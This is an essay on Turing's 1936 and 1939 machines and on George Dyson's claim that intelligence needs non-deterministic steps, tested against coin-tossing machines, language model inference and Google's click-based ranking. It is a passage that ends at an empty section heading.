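# George Dyson on Turing's oracle machines and why real machine intelligence needs non-deterministic steps

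## What Turing's oracle machine is

George Dyson, a historian of science and technology, argues that real intelligence needs steps that a deterministic machine (one whose present state and input determine its every next step) cannot compute for itself. His model for such steps is the oracle machine, an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1939 and that gets some of its answers from an outside source. He says that search engines and networks already work this way, with their users acting as the oracle, and that the resulting systems are beyond programmable control. He made this argument in the book *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), in essays from 2005, 2013 and 2015 for Edge, a website of essays and talks on science, and at an Edge meeting in 2019.

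In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) complained that readers stop at Turing's 1936 paper and never get to the 1939 one, which he finds "much more interesting" because it deals with non-deterministic machines. Turing defined three different machines across the two papers, and whether "non-deterministic" is the right word for the oracle machine depends on exactly how he defined it.

### The machine of 1936

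In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing set out to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. He modelled his machine on someone working with pencil and squared paper. It has a tape of squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next. It may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. A table, which we would now call a program, lists what the machine does in each case.

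His first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, leaving a blank square after each digit:

| State | Scanned square | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, go right | b |
| b | blank | go right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, go right | d |
| d | blank | go right | a |

Turing then shows how to turn any such table into a single whole number. The four lines above become a 47-digit number. This number can go on another machine's tape as input. Turing describes a "universal" machine that reads the number of any other machine and carries out the same moves, much as a computer runs software. A machine can therefore be set to answer questions about other machines or itself.

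The halting problem is the best known of the problems that no machine can solve. It asks for a way to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops, and a short proof shows that no machine can do this. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year may stop the next day or never.

1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem. Given any program and input, H always finishes, and it prints "yes" if the program stops on that input and "no" if it does not.
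2. Write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own code. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own code. If D stops, then H printed "no", which means that D does not stop. If D does not stop, then H printed "yes", which means that it does.

Either way there is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Logicians call such a problem uncomputable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure gives the right answer in every case.

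In 1936 Turing answered a slightly different question from the halting problem. He asked whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever, and called a machine that does "circle-free". Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), traces the name of the halting problem, and apparently its first statement, to the logician Martin Davis in the 1950s. Turing's proof supposes that a test for circle-free machines exists, and uses it to build a machine that works through the numbers of all machines, picks out the circle-free ones, and writes down the first digit of the first one's output, the second digit of the second one's output, and so on. Eventually it reaches its own number. To write the next digit, it must now work out its own output up to and including that same digit, so it gets stuck. The test would have to pass this machine as circle-free, but the machine stops producing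 digits, so no such test exists.

### The choice machine

The machines so far are what Turing calls automatic. The 1936 paper also has a paragraph on "choice machines", whose tables leave some moves open. When the machine reaches one of these moves, it waits for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice. Turing had in mind work with axioms, where the rules usually permit several next lines in a proof and somebody has to pick one.

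Turing then leaves choice machines aside, and a footnote twenty pages later explains why he could. Suppose every choice is between 0 and 1. A finished proof then corresponds to a finite string of choices i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, and the number 2ⁿ + i₁·2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + iₙ identifies the string. For instance, the choices 1, 0, 1 give 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. An automatic machine can count upwards from 1 and try the proof corresponding to each number. It will eventually reach every proof the operator could have found, though perhaps after an extremely long time. The operator's choices therefore save work, but they do not increase the set of proofs a machine can find.

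### One call to the oracle

Counting cannot replace an oracle. Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, the 1939 paper that came out of his doctoral thesis at Princeton, supposes that we have "some unspecified means" of solving a certain class of problems. He calls it a kind of oracle and declines to go into its nature, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". He then adds it to an ordinary machine as one extra basic operation. A call goes like this:

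1. Following its table, the machine writes a question on the tape and marks the squares that hold it.
2. It enters a special state, which Turing labels o. The table has no line for o.
3. The oracle settles the question. If the answer is yes, the machine goes into a state p; if no, into a state t.
4. The table does have lines for p and t, so the machine carries on by fixed rules until it next enters o.

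All that comes in from outside is one yes or no per call.

In the textbook case, the machine has an oracle for the halting problem. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A simple program can try every combination in turn and stop at the first one that works. An ordinary machine running this program would find a solution if there were one, but there is none, so it searches forever and never reports anything. Instead of running the search, an oracle machine writes the program's code on its tape, enters state o, and comes out in state t, because the program never stops. The table's line for t then prints "true". We know the oracle's answer in this case because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

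An oracle machine can also alternate calls to the oracle with ordinary computation. Suppose we want the longest time that any program of at most a hundred symbols runs before stopping, leaving out those that never stop. The machine lists the programs, calls the oracle once for each, discards those that run forever, runs the rest to the end and keeps the largest step count. No Turing machine can do this for every program length. If one could, it could also solve the halting problem by running any program for the maximum number of steps for its length and, if the program was still going, reporting that it would never stop.

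Turing's own oracle answered harder questions, which he called number-theoretic. These ask whether a function of a certain simple kind, computable for every input, equals 0 for infinitely many whole numbers. They can also be written in the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?" Turing's examples were two problems then unsolved, Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. He also showed that every number-theoretic question amounts to asking whether some machine is circle-free, meaning that it keeps printing digits forever. A halting oracle isn't powerful enough to settle that. It can determine whether a machine will print a millionth digit, by determining whether the program "run until the millionth digit, then stop" ever stops, but showing this way that the digits never run out would take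 infinitely many calls to the oracle.

Either oracle gives the one correct answer to each question, so two runs of the same table from the same tape, with the same oracle, go through exactly the same moves. The operator of a choice machine, by contrast, may pick 0 on one run and 1 on the next. Dyson calls the oracle machine "a non-deterministic machine", which is right only in the sense that the table alone does not determine the move out of state o.

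### Why one oracle is never enough

Turing introduced the oracle to prove a negative result, and his whole treatment of it takes up less than two pages of a 68-page paper. The proof can be shown by repeating the halting proof with every program allowed to call the halting oracle. If some oracle machine H could decide whether any oracle machine ever stops, then D, which uses H as before, would also be an oracle machine, and running D on its own description would produce the same contradiction. The oracle doesn't help because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and D is an oracle machine. Turing gives the argument for circle-free machines, almost unchanged from his 1936 version.

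A stronger oracle could decide halting for machines equipped with the first. But machines equipped with the stronger oracle have their own halting problem, which that oracle cannot solve, and the same holds for every stronger oracle after it. In section 9 of the paper, Turing applies the argument to a different oracle and gets the same result. In the 1940s the logician Emil Post developed the idea into a theory of "degrees of unsolvability", which ranks uncomputable problems by whether an oracle for one would make another solvable. Copeland judges that the oracle machine has influenced mathematical logic considerably more than the 1939 paper's main subject has.

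### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing was studying how far mathematics can get without unexplained insight. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. A mathematician who sees that the statement is true can add it as an axiom, but the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own, and so does the next. Turing studied endless series of such systems, which he labelled with ordinals, the numbers used to count past infinity. There is no mechanical method for telling whether a formula really represents an ordinal, so somebody has to recognise it by insight.

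Section 11 names the two things this involves, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition, for Turing, means making "spontaneous judgments" that a person does not reach by conscious reasoning. He adds that these judgments are often, but by no means always, correct. For instance, we may just see that every whole number splits into primes in only one way, and find a detailed proof later. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps figures or drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the remaining intuitive steps. Turing gives an example of ingenuity in a letter of about 1940 to Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician who had introduced him to logic. He is searching through all possible formulae for one with a certain property when a bystander writes one down and says "try that". It does not matter how the bystander found it, since a simple calculation confirms that it is right.

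In principle, mathematics can do without ingenuity, because a machine can list every proof that a system's rules allow until it reaches the wanted one. This is the same method as in the 1936 footnote. Gödel's work showed that mathematics cannot eliminate intuition in the same way. Turing's scheme confines intuition to judging whether a given formula represents an ordinal, and leaves every other step to rules.

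Turing does not say that the oracle represents intuition, though it is natural to read it that way. He introduces the oracle in section 4 and discusses intuition and ingenuity some forty pages later, in section 11, where he never mentions the oracle. However, the oracle in section 9 recognises formulae that represent ordinals, which is the task Turing gives to intuition in section 11. In a footnote to section 11, he also writes that a judgment of this kind is equivalent to judging that a number-theoretic proposition is true, which is the sort of question his first oracle settles. Copeland reads the sections together: if mathematicians used intuition only on questions that the oracle can decide, some mathematical truths would still escape them. That seems a fair account of what the oracle argument contributes to the paper, though it concerns how much intuition mathematics needs and leaves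 open what intuition is.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges treats the link between the oracle and intuition as one possible interpretation, and notes that Newman wrote in 1955 that the oracle resembles a mathematician "having an idea". But he thinks the oracle cannot literally be a human faculty, because it tells at once whether any machine is circle-free, which no person can do. Turing also proved that oracle machines have unsolvable problems of their own, which is a difficulty for the view that an oracle captures intuition completely. Another difference is that the oracle never makes mistakes, while intuition as Turing describes it does.

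Hodges thinks that Newman's remark fits the oracle of section 9 better than it fits the original oracle. He also rejects Copeland's suggestion that the oracle might count as a "black box" component in a new class of machines. On his reading, one can safely say that Turing was interested in uncomputable operations while he was studying how mathematicians see truths they have not reached by rule. Hodges adds that by 1945 uncomputable intuition had disappeared from Turing's thought, and the ideas that replaced it were all computable.

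## Dyson's claim that intelligence needs non-deterministic steps

Hodges thinks that Turing had given up on uncomputable intuition by 1945. Dyson builds an account of thinking on it. Dyson (2012), in *Turing’s Cathedral*, suggested that intelligence may work more like the oracle machine than like the universal machine: it follows logical steps for a while, and then intuition bridges the gap to the next stretch of logic. In 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Dyson (2015), in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, replied that no individual deterministic machine will ever think in the sense that we do. He never sets the argument out step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

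1. Thinking is partly logical, but intuition has to carry it across the gaps that logic leaves.
2. Creative, intuitive thinking takes a machine that can make mistakes, abandon logic from one moment to the next, and learn.
3. A deterministic machine cannot do these things.
4. So no single deterministic machine can think as we do, though a non-deterministic one might.

Dyson leaves the third step unstated, and most of the trouble lies there.

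Dyson also allows that "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines" might think, and says we already have one proof that such networks can learn to, presumably the brain. It isn't obvious where such a network gets its non-determinism. If every machine in it is deterministic and every message takes a fixed time to arrive, the network is one large deterministic machine, and a single computer can simulate it. The non-deterministic steps must come from something else, such as electrical noise, messages that arrive in an unpredictable order, or people. Dyson's main example is the users of search engines.

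### Turing on mistakes and chance

Dyson supports his claim with Turing's remark in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". The playwright Richard Foreman had asked whether programmers could make computers commit mistakes and turn them into something new, and Dyson answered with the remark in Foreman and Dyson's *The Pancake People, or, "The Gods Are Pounding My Head"* (2005).

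Turing was replying to an argument from Gödel's theorem. According to the argument, any given machine fails to answer some mathematical questions, while mathematicians seem able to keep finding new methods for them, so the mind must be more than a machine. In 1948 Turing pointed out that this depends on the machine never making mistakes, which he said is not a requirement for intelligence.

No program can correctly answer every question about whether a given program will halt, but a program that is allowed to make mistakes can easily answer them all. It can run the given program for a million steps and, if that program is still going, report that it will never stop. This answer is wrong for a program that stops at step 1,000,001, but every step that produced it is deterministic, so a machine can be fallible without non-deterministic steps. A machine can also abandon logic without them, since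 a program can print contradictions while strictly following its rules.

Learning is a harder case. *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland 2008) collects Turing's remarks on it, including his 1947 suggestion that a machine might alter its own instructions until they were unrecognisable. Copeland interprets these remarks to mean that a mind is equivalent to a different Turing machine at each stage of its development, and that learning turns one into the next. This answers the argument from Gödel, because his theorem applies to each machine separately. But if learning itself follows computable rules, one machine can run through all the stages, as Gödel remarked about a similar idea. Any uncomputability would have to come from how the stages change, and Copeland guesses that Turing would have named randomness as its source.

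Turing wanted chance in his machines. In a lecture of about 1951 he recommended a "random element", so that a machine's experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. Dyson's best evidence is the Manchester Mark I, a computer that Turing helped to develop. In 1949 Turing gave it a random number generator driven by electronic noise, which in Dyson's words let the machine "occasionally take a wild guess". However, Turing also wrote in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because the machine could get a similar effect from the digits of π, which are computable. Turing thought chance was useful, but there is little sign that he thought intelligence required it.

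### Why a coin adds no new answers

In his 2019 talk, Dyson said that by the time of the oracle machine Turing had realised that deterministic machines "were not that interesting". This conflates non-determinism with access to an oracle, which are different ways of going beyond a fixed table of instructions. An oracle's power comes from the answers it gives. Suppose an endless book lists, for every program, whether it stops. A machine that consults the book can do everything a machine with a halting oracle can do, even though the book never changes and every step of using it is determined.

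The choice machine is closer to what Dyson describes, because its operator could have chosen differently. But Turing's 1936 footnote showed that those choices only save work.

Something similar holds for programs that use chance. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin three times and then answers yes or no. Of the eight equally likely sequences of tosses, six lead to "yes" and two to "no". A deterministic program can run the original on all eight sequences, count the answers, and report the majority. It always gives the answer that the original gives most of the time.

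In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a much more general version, which covers machines that toss coins forever and print endless lists. Phillips goes through their definitions in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*. The machine reads 0s and 1s from a random device that produces a 1 with probability p. It counts as listing a set if each member has a better than even chance of eventually appearing in the output, and nothing else does. If p is a computable number, meaning a machine can work out its digits one by one, a deterministic machine can list the same set. The deterministic machine goes through all sequences of one toss, then two, then three, and so on. For each item, it adds up the probability of the sequences that make the original machine print it, and prints the item once the total passes one half. A stricter definition, on which the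 machine must have some chance of printing exactly the whole set, gives the same result.

A fair coin has p = ½, so it adds nothing. The exception is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. If the binary digits of p encoded the answers to the halting problem, a machine could toss the coin many times, estimate p from the share of 1s, and read off the answers. It would need roughly 4ᵏ tosses to reach the k-th digit. Such a coin acts as an oracle because its bias is a fixed number that contains the answers, and the randomness of the tosses only makes that number slower to read.

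The theorem also limits how far Copeland's suggestion can support Dyson's claim. An endless series of fair coin tosses will, with probability 1, produce a sequence that no machine can compute, so randomness is a source of uncomputability. But a second series will produce a different sequence, and neither is related to which programs stop. A machine cannot use the tosses to settle a question that it could not settle without them.

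None of this concerns speed, a caveat stated in the 1956 paper. If a program tosses its coin a hundred times, trying every sequence takes more than 10³⁰ runs. Dyson's book has an example of how chance can save work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wanted to know how often a game of solitaire is won, and saw that playing a hundred games and counting the wins was far more practical than working through all the combinations of cards.

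In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, which partly answers complexity theory's question of how much chance can help computation in general. L is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve with very little memory, growing only as the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the equivalent class for programs that may toss coins and have a small chance of error. The two classes are equal, so tossing coins doesn't let programs solve more problems, even with so little memory. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called this one of the great conjectures of its kind short of P = BPP, the same claim for programs that run in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Yet the same batch of results included new algorithms that toss coins, including one that estimates the number of ways to pair off all the points of a network. Chance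 remains useful for designing algorithms, even where it is provably unnecessary.

### From "non-deterministic" to "analog"

Dyson's emphasis has moved from non-determinism to analog computing. The analog idea was already present in 2005, when he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's view that the nervous system's messages are statistical. He applied this to Google, where he thought what connects to what, and how often, matters more than the underlying code. By 2012 he was calling search engines and social networks "analog computers of unprecedented scale". In 2015 he wrote that machines that think for themselves are more likely to be analog than digital, though they may be analog processes running on digital parts.

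"Analog" and "non-deterministic" mean different things. A slide rule is analog but gives the same reading every time for the same setting, while the Manchester computer was digital but non-deterministic because it had a noise-driven random number generator.

At the 2019 meeting Dyson defended the analog version with an analogy from the mathematics of infinity. You can count strings of digital code one by one, even if there are infinitely many, but you can't count the points on a line this way, and a piece of the line has as many points as the whole. In the same way, he said, "the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum", while a digital machine is limited to what can be counted, however large it grows.

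Several scientists in the room objected that real signals are nothing like an ideal line. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer designer, said that noise is an engineering problem which analog and digital systems handle differently. An analog system filters out certain frequencies, while a digital one rules out values between its permitted levels. Either can be as precise as you like, so he saw no qualitative difference between them. He answered the point about cutting the line by saying that half of an analog signal has proportionally twice as much noise. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, added that reducing the fluctuations in a signal takes power, and takes more as the tolerance shrinks.

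Seth Lloyd, another physicist, thought that Shannon's theory of communication had settled the matter in the 1940s. A noisy continuous signal with limited power and bandwidth carries only a limited number of bits per second. Shannon's formula for the limit is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second, even though its voltage varies continuously.

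If the analogy held literally, an analog machine might store an uncomputable number and use it as an oracle. Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot proposed something of this kind in 1999, in which the number would be the exact charge in a capacitor. Hodges, in *Machines and Oracles*, replied that a computable number can come as close as you like to any uncomputable one, so the machine would need to measure the charge with infinite precision. Matter doesn't have properties defined so exactly. That seems enough to rule out the continuum as a source of Dyson's extra steps.

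When Hillis wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete, Dyson conceded, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it." He then argued instead that nervous systems have no program, and that we go wrong in assuming "there has to be an algorithm". The roboticist Rodney Brooks had also said that organisation matters more than whether a machine is analog or digital. The point about programs is a better version of Dyson's claim, but it no longer separates analog machines from digital ones. Nobody writes the rules by which a neural network recognises a cat. Training adjusts millions of connection strengths until the network can do it, and an ordinary digital computer then carries out the arithmetic.

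### Seeds and sampling in language models

Language models are a good test of the original claim because they look non-deterministic. A model asked the same question twice will often give two different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how this happens. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In the paper's example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens: look up the order (0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). The program lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a number between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.5 selects "look up", and a draw of 0.7 selects "escalate".

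The draws normally come from a pseudo-random number generator, which uses fixed arithmetic. A toy version might start from 7, and at each step multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. This gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Dividing each by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875, so if the system faced the same four options each time, it would look up the order three times and then escalate. The starting number is called the seed, and starting from 7 again would produce the same three look-ups and the same escalation.

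In practice, a fixed seed is often not enough to make a model's output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always chose the most probable token, so no random draws were involved. It still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

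The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. With software that keeps the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

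LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended this to runs with sampling, so that the same input and seed always gave the same text. LMSYS also repeated a whole training run and got identical curves, so learning can be deterministic too. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that the deterministic modes of two widely used systems still gave mismatched scores under some conditions. Their own system's scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and they proved that the scores would keep matching regardless of what else the server was handling, given certain assumptions about the hardware and software.

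A busy server of this kind is a non-deterministic network of deterministic machines. The same full set of requests always produces the same answers, but each user's answers depend on what other users send. If Dyson were right about what non-determinism contributes, removing it should make the models less intelligent, and there is no sign of that. In one of the Thinking Machines experiments, removing it helped. Small numerical differences between two copies of a model made a training run collapse unless the researchers corrected for them, and with identical arithmetic the training went smoothly.

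### A formula that brute force would probably have missed

Dyson could answer that repeatable machines only do routine work, and that the intuitive leaps are still missing. Mathematics is a fair place to look for such leaps, since Turing discussed them there. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, described a formula that somebody had found using Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn several complex numbers into equally many new ones. It says that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. The formula shows that this is false for three numbers. It meets the local condition everywhere, because a certain determinant always equals −2, but it sends three different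 points, (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−¼, 0, 0).

Checking this takes a few minutes, but finding it was much harder. Polynomials of this size would normally give a determinant with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must cancel out, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such an example. The example closely resembles the bystander's suggestion that Turing used to illustrate ingenuity in his letter to Newman. The model evidently didn't find it by exhaustive search, and it crossed the kind of gap that Dyson thinks requires a non-deterministic machine.

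The method doesn't require physical chance. One deterministic computer could repeat the run that produced the formula if it had a record of the seed, the inputs and the order of the additions. The seed may have come from electrical noise, but it is a short number that contains no information about polynomials.

In 1939 Turing offered the Riemann hypothesis as a question for his oracle. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis, in a proof of 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. This does not make the models oracles, because a problem is uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many questions. For any single yes-or-no question, there is a trivial program that prints the right answer, even if nobody knows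 which program it is. The halting problem remains unsolvable, but it is hard to see why intelligence should need a solution to it, since mathematicians have none either.

These results count heavily against the claim that creative steps need a machine whose next step is not determined. Dyson wrote that no deterministic machine will think "in the sense that we think", and he could still insist that the models do something else. But he would then need to explain what thinking adds if machines without it can settle problems that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations. Turing's point about fallibility still holds, because language models guess, are often wrong, and do much better when something checks their guesses. A version of the claim about outside help also holds. Fable was deterministic in the sense that matters here, but it had learned from a huge amount of human writing,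 and no theorem about coins shows that a machine could have done without that.

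## How search engines and networks draw on human choices

Dyson's clearest example of a machine with outside help is the search engine. In *Turing's Cathedral*, he describes it as a "finite-state, deterministic machine" except where people make "a nondeterministic choice" about which results to click. Each click changes the machine's state for later searches and adds a little to its knowledge. Dyson concludes that this is "what Turing defined as an oracle machine."

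For Dyson, Google's users are the oracle that it consults. In the discussion that followed his 2005 exchange with Foreman, the writer Steven Johnson assigned the roles the other way round, as most people would, when he described typing a query into Google to "see what the oracle turns up".

### From crawling to clicking

A search engine works in a loop:

1. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find.
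2. Other programs build an index, which lists the pages that contain each word.
3. When someone types a query, the engine looks up matching pages and gives each one a score.
4. It shows the pages with the highest scores, usually about ten at a time.
5. The person clicks on a result, or on none.
6. The engine records what happened and uses it to adjust later scores.

Dyson's passage is about the click, but search engines also draw on choices people made earlier. People wrote the pages and decided what to link to, and Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated each link as a kind of vote. In *Engineers' Dreams*, a short story about Google, Dyson (2008) puts answering requests at only a third of a search engine's work, with crawling and indexing making up the rest.

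Raw click counts are misleading because people look at the top of the page first. Suppose an engine shows 1,000 people result A first and result B second, and A gets 300 clicks while B gets 270. If everyone looks at A but only 60% look at B, only 600 people had a chance to choose B.

| Result | Clicks | People who looked | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shown first | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| B, shown second | 270 | 600 | 45% |

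People who notice B are more likely to click on it, so the engine moves B up.

The decision depends heavily on the 60% figure. If 90% of people looked at B, its corrected rate would be 270 ÷ 900, or 30%, and there would be no reason to move it. An engine can measure the effect of position by swapping the two results for a random sample of users. If B gets 450 clicks per 1,000 showings in first place and 270 in second, second place gets about 60% as much attention. In an experiment reported in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims and colleagues secretly swapped Google's top two results for some of the student participants, who still clicked more often on whichever came first.

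### What Google does with clicks

Much of what outsiders know about Google's use of clicks comes from an antitrust case the US government brought in 2020, in which Google's engineers had to testify. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that user data is "a critical input" at every stage of the search process. A year later he decided on remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which describes the systems involved.

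One of them, Navboost, records which results people click for each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". A larger log, Glue, covers the rest of the results page, including images and maps, and also records where people hover and how long they stay. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from around the world. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to receive that much data.

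A table of past clicks is little help with a query that nobody has typed before. Another Google system, RankEmbed, is particularly good with rare queries. This neural network can find suitable pages even when the query leaves out some of the relevant words. Google trains it on part of 70 days of search logs, together with scores that human raters give to search results. It uses a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models and gives better results.

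Engineers also make some of the choices. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes a court document describing how they look at the data and set the thresholds for some ranking signals by hand. The same document describes a click measure, which Google had for years denied using, based on how long people stayed on a page before going back to the results.

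The evidence supports Dyson's general picture, but he overstated how directly clicks change the machine. He wrote that the machine incorporates them immediately, but Google has to retrain RankEmbed to take in fresh data. Clicks are also only one of Google's sources of knowledge. Its Knowledge Graph, a database of 5 billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections between them, helps it answer factual questions. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that clicks and queries do not play a "particularly meaningful" role in building it.

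Mehta ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors. Google objected that a competitor could use the data to train a language model that mimics its rankings. If Google is right, a machine with a log of other people's choices could do much of Google's work without consulting any users of its own, but not for long. Training data, unlike the answers of Turing's oracle, needs updating, so the District Court required Google to share the data more than once.

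Google is appealing. Its vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland (2026), argued in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing search data would put Americans' privacy at risk. In May, Mehta refused to pause the order because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice defended the order in October in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

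### How a click differs from an oracle's answer

A search engine broadly resembles an oracle machine because it follows fixed rules between answers from outside, in this case its users' clicks. But Turing's oracle is always right and answers questions that no machine can settle, and nobody has shown that clicks have either property.

People click on misleading headlines, and they click by accident. They can also cheat. In the example above, 151 fake searches that each end in a click on A would put A back on top. Both results would then have 1,151 showings. A would have 451 clicks, and B's 270 would count as 450 after correcting for the 60% who look.

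Navboost is computable because it is a finite table, and a program can simply contain a copy of any finite table. Before people click, the engine lacks information. Similarly, no program can work out a stranger's phone number without any data, but phone numbers are still computable. A click on one of ten results supplies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information.

Turing's choice machine of 1936 is a closer match, since it waits for a person who could choose either way. But its operator's choices are arbitrary, and arbitrary clicks would give a search engine no useful information. In his exchange with Foreman, Dyson called people the "unpredictable but statistically critical synapses" of the network, and the engine uses the statistical part. If each of 1,000 people has a 30% chance of clicking on A, no one can predict any one person's click, but the total will usually fall between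 about 270 and 330. The ranking depends on that fairly stable total. The unpredictability of individual clicks is noise, and with less of it the engine would need fewer clicks. This counts against Dyson's idea that users are valuable because their choices are non-deterministic.

### Questions that nobody can state exactly

Dyson had already given a better account of what people contribute in a 2005 essay, also called *Turing's Cathedral*. He divides problems into three kinds. Computable problems have a procedure that gives the answer. Uncomputable problems, such as the halting problem, have an exact description but no such procedure. The third kind is questions that a computer could answer in principle if we could ask them in language exact enough for it. He thinks most of our living and thinking involves questions of this third kind.

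Dyson's example is that it is easier to draw something that looks like a cat than to say exactly what makes it look like one. A child scribbles until something on the page happens to resemble a cat. A machine could do the scribbling, but a person has to recognise which scribble looks like a cat.

Someone who types "jaguar" into a search engine may want the animal or the car, and nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a page about either worth reading. But people can recognise a useful page when they find one, and their clicks give the engine examples to use in place of a rule.

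Dyson quotes Turing's wartime assistant Irving J. Good, who said in 1958 that a large enough random machine "will contain every network that will ever be required". If he was right, selecting the right network becomes more important. Even a network of 300 connections, each either on or off, has more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. People's judgments are valuable because they help narrow down the possibilities.

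This explains well why click feedback works, but it has little to do with Turing's oracle. An oracle machine writes an exact question on its tape and only the answer is hard to get, whereas the hard part of searching for a good page is stating the question. Cooper (2012) notes in *The Incomputable Alan Turing* that about three centuries before mathematicians gave "incomputable" a precise meaning, people used the word for whatever they could not calculate or estimate. What makes a page worth reading is incomputable in that everyday sense, but nobody has shown that it is incomputable in the mathematical sense.

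### Soare's case for oracle machines

In *Turing Oracle Machines, Online Computing, and Three Displacements in Computability Theory* (2009), the logician Robert Soare argued that most real computing is potentially online or interactive, meaning that a computer exchanges information with something outside it while it runs. An ordinary Turing machine has all its input from the start and then works alone. Soare therefore considers the oracle machine the more important idea, with the ordinary machine as a special case. His argument does not require uncomputable answers, because in the modern theory an oracle can hold any set of numbers, computable or not, so a database can serve as one.

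Critics of stronger claims about interaction reply that it adds only what the input contains. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), Martin Davis argued that proposed machines for computing the uncomputable produce uncomputable results only because somebody has put uncomputable numbers in. In *Are There New Models of Computation?* (2007), Cockshott and Michaelson disputed the claim by the computer scientists Peter Wegner and Eugene Eberbach that interactive systems can do more than Turing machines. Their point also applies to search. If we record every query and click that an engine receives and put the record on a Turing machine's tape, the machine can produce the same rankings without live users.

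Both replies came out before Soare's paper, and he could accept them. Any oracle machine computation that finishes has called the oracle only finitely many times, so an ordinary machine with those answers already on its tape would finish in the same way.

But what people click on depends on what the engine shows them. If B had been on the tenth page of results, hardly anyone would have seen it, and the record of clicks would contain almost no evidence of whether people liked it. An engine that is still running can move B up and collect that evidence. Interaction therefore lets an engine obtain information it could not have computed on its own, but an ordinary machine given the same information could compute anything from it that the engine can. The comparison with oracle machines probably can't support a stronger claim than this.

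### Text and ratings in language models

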